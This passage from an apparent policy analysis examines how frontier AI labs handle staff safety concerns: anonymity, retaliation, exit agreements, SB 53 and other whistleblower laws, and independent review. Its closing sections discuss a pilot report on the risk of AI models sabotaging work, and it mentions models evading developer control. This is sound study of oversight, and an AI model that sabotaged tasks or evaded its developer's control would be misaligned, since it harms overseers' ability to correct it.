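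The content of a report can identify its author, as metadata can. Suppose six people have seen the engineer's test results, and she is the only one who complained about the tools in a meeting. Her manager thinks someone who has already objected is ten times as likely to file a report as any one of the other five. He would put the probability that she wrote it at 10 in 15, or about 67%. If 100 people had seen the results, the same reasoning would put it at about 9%.

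Labs often have good reason to keep the groups that see sensitive results small. Hundreds of people shouldn't be able to read detailed findings about biological weapons, for example. But when few people have access, it is easier to work out who reported a concern, so anonymity is hardest to protect for the staff who have the most alarming information.

OpenAI's advice to start with normal business channels makes this worse. If the engineer objects in a meeting and her colleagues don't fix the tests, everyone who was there already knows her view by the time she turns to the anonymous line. The policy allows staff to escalate at any time, so she can use the line first, but she has to guess in advance that ordinary discussion will fail.

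Rules can do more than technology to prevent this kind of identification. The 2024 policy prohibited OpenAI's personnel from trying to find out who had reported anonymously. The 2026 policy doesn't repeat that prohibition, and a ban on retaliation doesn't fully replace it, since a manager can discover who complained without punishing anyone. In the EU appendix, OpenAI promises to share information from which someone could deduce a reporter's identity only with authorised personnel, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires wider disclosure. Staff in San Francisco need that promise just as much, and it's hard to see why OpenAI couldn't extend it to them.

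Compliance could also ask every team testing for dangerous capabilities to document its tools and time limits, rather than asking only the biological weapons team why it used poor tools. The engineer's team would then be one of several. This takes longer, which is a serious drawback three weeks before a release, and a suspicious manager may still guess who made the report. A lab should tell people in small teams that it can withhold their names but that others may still work out who they are. They can then decide whether to report anyway, find colleagues who will report with them, or get legal advice first.

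### When a conversation becomes a report

Under Anthropic's policy, an informal conversation doesn't trigger an investigation unless someone formally submits the matter. A good argument for this is that people need to be able to ask the RSO whether a skipped test is a problem without opening an inquiry into a colleague. If every worried remark started a formal process, staff would make fewer of them. Requiring a formal submission also makes clear when the company's obligations began.

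An employee may think she has filed a report when she hasn't. The engineer might spend an hour explaining the weak tests to a senior executive, see him take notes, and go back to work believing that someone is looking into it. If the model is released three weeks later, the executive can truthfully say that nobody filed a report.

OpenAI distinguishes less clearly between discussing a concern and reporting it. For misconduct, telling a manager counts as reporting. Safety concerns normally begin as discussion, and Compliance starts its review when someone escalates them. OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly through the right channel, which should catch some of the concerns that employees raise only with their managers. But the policy doesn't explain how to tell a concern that needs escalation from an ordinary disagreement about a launch, and a manager with a deadline has a strong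 incentive to treat it as an ordinary disagreement.

Either lab could fix most of this with little effort. Anyone who hears a serious concern could end the conversation by asking, "Do you want me to submit this?" and then send a two-line note recording the answer. Employees could still think aloud, and both sides would have a record of what they agreed.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

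The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has done the closest public review of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. It reviewed the 2024 version with a group of whistleblowing experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had already begun revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version wholly or partly met eight of the 13, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy at any frontier lab.

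The three critical improvements were the central role for Compliance, which had partly replaced Legal; the separate category for safety concerns; and the deadlines. AIWI seems a little generous about the deadlines, because they don't apply to safety concerns, the category it most wanted OpenAI to handle well.

The policy provides no appeal and no direct route to the SSC for someone who disagrees with an outcome. AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance was of Legal, Human Resources and the executives. The policy doesn't establish that staff could enforce in court any promises that go beyond what the law already guarantees, and it doesn't describe any monitoring of whether the system works. AIWI also listed four duties under SB 53 that the policy omits: monthly updates to reporters, quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notices to staff about their rights, and a separate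 process for complaints about senior leaders.

AIWI was assessing a written policy and accepted that OpenAI might do some of these things in practice without writing them down. But an unwritten practice does little to help a frightened employee who is reading the policy to decide whether to report. AIWI thought well-informed insiders might avoid the channel for this reason, especially if their concern involved senior leaders or a catastrophic risk.

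It called its assessment preliminary and promised thorough evaluations of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. By October 2026, after the three dismissals, one of its leaders, Karl Koch, was writing about OpenAI very differently. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors argued that OpenAI had policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. The article is about the company's conduct and gives no reason to change the assessment of the policy's text, but it suggests that a good text does little to reassure people once they doubt the company behind it.

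### What the other labs publish

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies in January 2026, according to AIWI. Google's code of conduct, however, lists places to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation, for contractors as well as employees. Meta's code does much the same and refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which the Future of Life Institute couldn't find publicly. xAI says its employees are protected if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Microsoft's public code of conduct covers the whole company and lets staff report anonymously.

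The survey answers reveal some of the unpublished rules. Google DeepMind appears to have promised the most, with an acknowledgment within seven days, an update within 30, an outcome within 90, and a right to escalate above the investigators if they miss a deadline. xAI said its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. If that is still true, an xAI employee in the engineer's position could not report the concern under that policy.

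It is hard to know how much weight to give what a company tells a surveyor. The Future of Life Institute gave Google an average of 4.9 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, slightly ahead of OpenAI (4.8) and Anthropic (4.7) and well ahead of Meta (2.2) and xAI (1.0). But AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for labs to publish their policies, points out that a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands placed Google in the bottom three. The two evaluations used different criteria, so both could be fair. If Google published its policy, people could judge its quality for themselves.

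A policy on reporting procedures contains no model weights or training secrets, so the case for keeping it private is weak. Publishing it does expose a company to criticism, which some companies dislike. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one of them, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign.

### How several channels can confuse people

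Offering several channels protects against one recipient handling reports badly, but staff then have to choose between them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress required an outside review of the company's safety culture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. Boeing had a reporting programme called Speak Up alongside other ways to report, and the panel found that employees were confused about which system to use and when. Some of the people it interviewed also doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation.

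When staff are unsure where to report a concern, information can be lost even if everyone means well. An employee may put off reporting while she works out where to go, or she may choose an office that assumes another office is handling the problem. Separate inboxes can also hide a pattern, because three complaints about the same weak tests may each seem minor when they go to different places.

AI labs could have the same problem. An Anthropic employee has to choose among three safety channels and any others the unpublished policies provide. OpenAI's seven routes for reporting misconduct are less of a worry because the company promises that anyone who can't resolve a report will pass it on to someone who can. A rule like that, combined with a single shared record of every concern, gives staff most of the benefit of several channels without requiring them to work out who handles what.

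Staff also have to know that the channels exist. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier labs and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The interviews show that this problem exists at companies whose written policies may look fine, but not how common it is, because AIWI campaigns on the issue and the people who talk to it are probably more distrustful than average.

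### Signs that a channel is nominal

Some warning signs are visible in the policy itself, and others only to people who try to use it.

- Concerns about decisions that break no rule go to a suggestion forum, or back to the team that made the decision.
- Every route leads to the same office, and nobody can get around it if that office is the problem.
- Misconduct reports get a deadline and safety concerns don't.
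- The lab promises anonymity but doesn't forbid managers from working out who wrote a report, or warn people in small teams that they might.
- Staff learn only afterwards that the conversation they thought was a report didn't count as one.
- Anonymous reporters can't receive questions, so the lab closes their cases for lack of detail.
- Colleagues who have worked there for years give different answers about where a serious concern should go.

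None of these is conclusive, and the better published policies show some of them. The first two are the most worrying, because either may keep a valid concern from reaching anyone willing and able to act on it.

An employee can test a channel before she needs it. The engineer could ask Compliance who would read a report that biological weapons tests were weak, whether that person could contact the SSC, and how soon she would hear back. If the channel works, Compliance should be able to answer readily. But asking may carry some risk. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

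## Protecting staff who report

The engineer who thinks her lab's biological weapons tests are too weak may know where to report her concern and still keep it to herself, because she could face serious retaliation. Retaliation is any harm that people suffer because they raised a concern. Dismissal is the most visible kind, but managers can retaliate in many other ways, some of which leave almost no evidence.

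### What a reporter can lose

Equity is often the largest sum at stake. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, gradually over several years, and anyone who leaves usually forfeits the unvested part. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although early employees surely hold most of it.

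Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the usual American work visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a reputation for being difficult is hard to escape. People who joined a lab to make its models safer lose the access they need for that work, and some may mind that more than losing the money.

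Managers can retaliate quietly by using their ordinary powers. The engineer's manager might leave her out of the next launch meeting, give the next model's tests to a colleague, or write in her review that she is hard to work with. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Labs restrict sensitive results to people who need them, so a manager can cut off her access by deciding that she no longer needs it. She would then notice fewer problems and have weaker evidence for the ones she did notice.

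Most frontier labs have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The text that Kodama and Chen quote from it counts negative evaluations and hostile work environments as retaliation, along with dismissal and demotion. It is still hard to prove that a bad review was a punishment. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's promise to check on people 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, but the promise covers only cases of retaliation, discrimination and harassment. The check is also rather early, since a manager's next chance to cut someone's bonus or share grant may come much later.

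### Why a promise not to retaliate may not be binding

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. But most American employment is "at will", so either side can end it at any time, for any reason that a law or contract doesn't forbid. AIWI warned that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies routinely include such disclaimers.

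If the engineer's lab dismissed her and she sued over its broken promise, the lab could therefore reply that the policy was never part of her contract. A court might disagree, but she can't count on that. She would probably have to rely on a statute, which might not cover her concern. Anthropic's policy describes internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, but AIWI couldn't tell which law this claim relied on. To make its promise binding, a lab could write it into employment contracts and state that the at-will clause doesn't override it.

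She would also have to show why the lab dismissed her. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over the company's discussions of a report. Such a claim could keep the most useful emails from her.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to establish why someone was dismissed. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. That uncertainty alone could make them more cautious about raising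 concerns.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. It also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and people who turn it down are no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that its staff had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement to stay silent, and at first he was one of the few former employees who could talk about the arrangement.

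Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published more of the documents, including a termination letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose vested equity. The founding documents of the company that managed staff equity, signed by Altman, gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those terms, but the threat was clearly part of how OpenAI had set up staff pay.

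Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to tell former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual, and said it would remove those terms from the standard papers. They still had to protect confidential information.

That July, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had gone further, requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. SEC rules forbid both public and private companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

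OpenAI apparently never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but this is weak reassurance, because the company had no need to carry out the threat as long as people believed it and kept quiet. The agreement was also secret, so current staff couldn't easily learn what would happen if they left in protest. Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and note that Kokotajlo had little legal protection.

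### Questions about Anthropic's severance terms

A few weeks later Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them confidential. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

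McCandlish said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He said anyone who had signed an agreement was free to disclose it, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused them lost only the severance payment. The secrecy was similar, and the company explained the terms publicly, in a forum comment, only after someone else had raised the matter. A former employee who wanted to rely on that comment would be wise to ask for a signed release, because a forum comment is a weak basis for breaking a contract.

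### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. In 2023, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent some board members a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak.

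That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI had told him explicitly that the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned.

OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

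Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but the two may be more compatible than they look. A company can have a real complaint about a leak and still punish it more harshly because the person had annoyed its leaders. Since a dismissal may have more than one reason, it is more useful to ask whether the company would have done the same if the employee had never raised the concern. California's new law uses almost exactly that test.

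### The law in December 2026

No single law protects everyone at a frontier lab who raises a safety concern. These are the main laws that protect some of them, along with the leading federal bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it protect a report made only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Yes, if the recipient has suitable authority |
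| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | A breach of any law | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People working under EU law, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Yes |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies | Breaches of securities rules, and several kinds of fraud | Yes |
| Dodd–Frank Act (US) | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | No |
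| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former staff and contractors | Serious dangers, security vulnerabilities and breaches of federal law | Yes, if Congress passes it |

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California's whistleblower protections mostly covered people who reported lawbreaking. Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leaders, sued the company the following June. He alleges he had warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*. His case would probably have been weaker if he had warned only of danger. xAI did not immediately comment.

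### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report breaches of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. According to the text on FindLaw, they can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate the problem.

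It isn't clear which staff SB 53 protects. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. The law generally excludes contractors, even though labs often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. OpenAI may have adopted the broad reading, since it lets all staff use its anonymous channel for reports under the law.

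A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York, by contrast, protects people who report a serious danger to even one person.

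The engineer is almost certainly a covered employee, and biological weapons clearly fall within the definition. The law still may not protect her. Her complaint is that the tests were too poor to establish how dangerous the model is, so she may be unable to show reasonable cause to believe that a specific danger exists. Staff with the best grounds for demanding a better test may be unable to prove much until someone runs it.

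She would be safer if her lab's published framework promised adequate tools and time for such tests, because ignoring that promise would break SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects every California employee who reports a breach. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's policy advisers against protecting only reports of risks that violate company policy, because companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 reduces that incentive by also protecting reports of danger, but only for covered employees. For everyone else, a vaguer framework still leaves fewer breaches they can safely report.

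SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous reporting process and send monthly updates. At least once a quarter, these companies must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A board therefore can't easily claim that it never heard about a concern. But with a release three weeks away, the engineer's directors might not read about her concern until after the model is out.

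Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous process, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to be protected from retaliation. A sincere employee with little evidence could therefore use the process properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if her manager punishes her. The Institute for Law & AI also noted that companies aren't explicitly barred from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

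If a case reaches court, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard would suit a case like Aschenbrenner's well. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues and must weigh the chilling effect on other staff. Damages and legal fees are a more serious deterrent than the state fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation and trivial for a company this size.

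SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect staff who talk to journalists, the public or independent evaluators. It might therefore not have covered Mikita Balesni's conversations with outside safety organisations, which he says lost him OpenAI's trust.

From January 2027, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the Attorney General to publish annual, anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Even a rough count would be useful, because nobody outside the government currently knows whether staff use this protection.

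### Europe and the bills in Congress

The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen's timetable. It gives people whose contracts fall under EU law enforceable protection from retaliation. It is broader than SB 53, covering contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer for a report. It also protects going public in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent. If an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause.

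The directive still requires a breach of EU law, or reasonable grounds to suspect one, so a dispute over technical judgment may not qualify. It also offers little protection to someone employed in San Francisco. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger. The Act does not require a risk of 50 casualties.

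US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former staff and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

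Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

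Another bill could weaken existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). However, according to a summary that one of its sponsors released in November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. If the bill overrode California's duties, staff there would have fewer breaches to report, even if the ban on retaliation survived. The loss might be partial, because the bill would create federal duties.

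### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities violations, or certain kinds of fraud, to a supervisor or the government. The act also requires the board's audit committee to provide a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. It probably covers xAI's staff too, since xAI's parent company, SpaceX, listed in June 2026. It already covered Alphabet and Meta, which have been public for years.

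The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies, including double back pay, but only to employees who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act's protection against retaliation did not cover a vice president who had reported suspected securities violations to senior management, but not to the SEC, before he lost his job. An employee who reports to her company first therefore has less protection than one who goes to the SEC. She can still use Sarbanes–Oxley if the company is listed, but usually not if she works at an unlisted lab.

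Neither law is about AI safety, but a listed lab makes many statements to investors about its risks, and an employee may be protected if she reports one that she reasonably believes is materially false. For example, if Anthropic told investors that it thoroughly tested every model for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, an employee who knew otherwise might have a case. She probably wouldn't if Anthropic had instead said that such tests can miss things, which is the kind of statement most companies' lawyers prefer.

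A stock market listing also changes the financial consequences of reporting a concern. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most will have to schedule sales at least 30 days ahead, and many of them 60, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who has sold some shares can better afford to lose her job. But a public warning could now lower the share price within minutes, which would make her colleagues poorer. Scheduling sales in advance also lets executives share sensitive information with staff more freely, so more people may be able to notice a problem.

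### How dangerous it is to report internally

AIWI reported that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. It also cited research by Kohn and colleagues, who looked at retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws and found that more than nine in ten involved someone who had reported internally. Stephen Kohn is a whistleblower lawyer who leads the National Whistleblower Center.

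These numbers give the share of retaliation victims who reported internally, so they don't measure how likely internal reporting is to lead to retaliation. The share would be high even if reporting internally were much safer than reporting externally, because most people start internally. AIWI itself noted that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 came from people who had reported internally first, and expected the share in AI to be at least as high.

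If 75% of everyone who reported did so internally first, that group suffered retaliation about 6.3 times as often as the rest (95/75 divided by 5/25). If the true share were 90%, the ratio would fall to 2.1, and at 95% there would be no difference. The 6.3 deserves little weight because the 75% comes from successful cases, a different group from the retaliation victims.

Even if the difference is real, it may exist because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about, and people who go quietly to the SEC may stay unknown. Retaliation also drives people to the SEC who would otherwise have let the matter drop, which inflates the share of internal reporters among the victims. Neither figure shows how many of the people who report internally suffer for it, which is what an employee most needs to know. The evidence supports getting legal advice before making a serious report, but not avoiding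 internal channels altogether, especially for a concern that only the lab can fix in time.

### Signs that protection exists only on paper

Exit agreements help show whether a lab protects staff who report concerns, because the lab writes them for people it no longer needs to impress. It is a bad sign if an agreement puts vested pay at risk, gives the person only a few days to sign, or forbids them to mention it. A lab that has dropped such terms should be willing to show current staff the standard agreement and to write to each former employee releasing them from the old terms.

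Employment contracts matter more than handbooks. If the contract lets the company ignore the handbook's promise of protection, that promise depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. A promise that covers only people who turn out to be right is also nearly useless, because an engineer who reports a problem can't know whether she is right until someone reruns the tests.

Quiet retaliation is harder to detect from documents. One sign of weak protection against it is that a manager whose decision an engineer challenged still writes her review and decides which results she can see. Another is that the lab tracks dismissals but never compares the pay, promotions and project access of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues.

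She could also ask whether the lab has ever disciplined a manager for retaliating. If it hasn't, every manager may have behaved well, or nobody may have checked.

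## Examining a concern independently

Suppose the engineer has reported that her lab's biological weapons tests are too weak, and nobody has punished her. Someone has to find out whether she is right. A good examiner understands the tests and has no stake in the answer, but few people at a frontier lab meet both conditions. The people who know most about getting dangerous help out of a model probably designed the tests, ran them or approved the results, and most people with no stake in the tests don't know enough to judge them.

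In a hypothetical case, staff raise 100 concerns, 20 of them sound. An expert from the team whose decisions are in dispute upholds six sound concerns and two unsound ones. An independent generalist upholds 12 sound concerns and 32 unsound ones. The generalist catches twice as many real problems, but 73% of the concerns he upholds are unsound, so managers will soon discount whatever he finds. The expert's findings are usually correct, so people will trust them, which makes the 14 real problems he dismissed harder to notice.

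An expert who chose the testers' tools presumably thought they were good enough, and even an honest one will tend to think so again when a colleague asks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations too. They want to release the model quickly, so they may unknowingly play down worrying results.

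A lab can partly solve this by having someone independent write down the question, choose experts from outside the team to do the technical work, and check that their answer follows from their evidence. In the engineer's case, biologists from another team or an outside organisation could rerun the tests. This takes time and means showing sensitive results to more people.

### Who could do the examining

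| Examiner | What the lab gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| An executive responsible for the safety framework | Knowledge of the rules and enough seniority to get answers quickly | Independence, if the concern implies that the executive got something wrong |
| A compliance team | Experience with confidentiality, record-keeping and fair procedure | Technical judgment, which it has to borrow from experts who may be involved |
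| Internal audit reporting to the board | Distance from management and a direct line to directors | Speed, and probably technical depth |
| A standing internal review team | Skilled critics who already know the models | Some distance, since they work alongside the people they criticise |
| A panel assembled for one concern | Expertise matched to the problem, with conflicted people left out | Time, and consistency between one panel and the next |

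An examiner's independence depends more on who appoints them, who can remove them and who sees the findings than on their job title. A panel of excellent biologists isn't very independent if the head of the launch chose all of them and can edit their report. A lab could also combine different kinds of examiner, for instance by having internal audit appoint a panel.

### What OpenAI's review examines

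OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts". They consider whether the right decision makers are acting or have acted on enough information. They may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement", or escalate it.

The engineer might be able to rely on the word "sufficient". If the tests can't show how dangerous the model is, the people deciding on the release don't have sufficient information, no matter how thoroughly they have been briefed. Reviewers who took this view would have to examine the tests. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether they should, though it could clarify this with one sentence in its policy. Even this reading wouldn't help someone who accepts the test results but thinks the executives are taking an indefensible risk.

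There is a reasonable case for reviewing only the process. American courts do something similar under the business judgment rule. When shareholders sue over a business decision that went badly, judges generally ask only whether the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome, not whether they were right. Judges know less about the business than directors do, and they already know how the decision turned out. Compliance officers are in a similar position when they review biologists. A process review is also quick, and it leaves responsibility with the people who made the decision. OpenAI describes the aim as providing additional input into safety decisions, so it doesn't call the review a formal investigation.

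Judges defer much less to directors who stood to gain personally, but OpenAI requires a conflict check only for misconduct reports, so the experts advising Compliance on a safety concern may have worked on the disputed decision. The losses from a director's honest business mistake also fall mostly on shareholders, who chose to invest, while the harm from a mistake about biological weapons falls mostly on people who never agreed to the risk. Some review of the substance of a concern seems worth the extra time when the possible harm is that large.

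### Anthropic's default examiner

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receives reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under version 3.4 of the policy, the same executive also approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees how the company carries out the RSP, makes sure that work has enough resources and interprets the policy's wording. A report that the company skipped a required test could therefore reach someone who approved the release, was responsible for the test and decides whether the policy required it.

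Combining these duties has advantages. The RSO can often tell at once whether something is a breach, and can order a fix without having to persuade another department. If the breach was accidental, the RSO may be the best person to tell.

The alternative recipients Anthropic offers must include at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO and, if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

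These rules cover who receives a report better than who examines it. The RSP doesn't specify who investigates, and the director who receives a complaint about the RSO need not come from outside management. Anthropic sets a much higher standard for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of how dangerous its models are. Those reviewers, and anyone above them in their own organisation, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. No Anthropic executive could meet that standard or should be expected to. But the company evidently understands that money and friendship can affect technical judgment, so it could at least name an independent investigator for the most serious reports.

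The engineer probably has no breach to report, but she might get her concern examined in a Risk Report. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, then sends the draft and the feedback to the chief executive and the RSO. After they approve the report, they must share the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes a well-argued objection difficult to suppress. But Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each release, and the directors normally see the feedback after the executives have decided.

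Anthropic has found weaknesses like hers before. A review of its first year under the RSP found evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and concluded that its various lapses had posed minimal risk. That may well have been true of the models of 2024, but Anthropic was judging its own tests. It now commissions a yearly outside review, which wouldn't necessarily have changed the conclusion because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were sound.

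### Dissent as part of the job

Most examinations begin with a complaint, but Anthropic has also tried assigning people to criticise an important safety judgment without waiting for one. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team exists to show how the company's methods for making models behave as intended could fail.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that misaligned actions by its models could contribute to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and found the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic let its Stress-Testing team read all the text removed from the public version and asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, the team had all the information that the report's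 authors had, checked their facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote what was basically a critique. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote a separate outside review, for which it also received an unredacted draft of the team's review (METR, 2025).

The Stress-Testing team disagreed with some of the framings in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) but agreed with its conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues acknowledged that both reviews of the report had raised doubts about its arguments and evidence in places. They largely agreed with the reviewers and thought more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published the report with both reviews instead of waiting for a consensus.

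Anthropic edited the report in response to the reviews. Bowman and colleagues also wrote that the work had led them to substantially revise their account of the main threats, and had supported changes to model training meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They credited the drafting and both review teams together for these results, so we can't tell how much the internal critics achieved alone.

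This is good evidence that Anthropic will let staff criticise its safety case in public, but weaker evidence that staff could stop anything. Opus 4 had been on sale for months when the report came out, and the RSP didn't yet require such a report for it, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between addressing the criticism and launching on time. The critics also endorsed the main conclusion, so this doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded to a review that rejected it.

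Even so, the arrangement solves a problem that hotlines don't. The reviewers didn't have to decide whether to speak up, because the company had asked them to find fault, and a manager would find it awkward to punish them for it. The engineer's lab could give the same assignment to a second group of biologists before every release, and she might then never need to file a report. But colleagues may come to discount such a team's objections, as they did with Hirschman's accepted dissenters.

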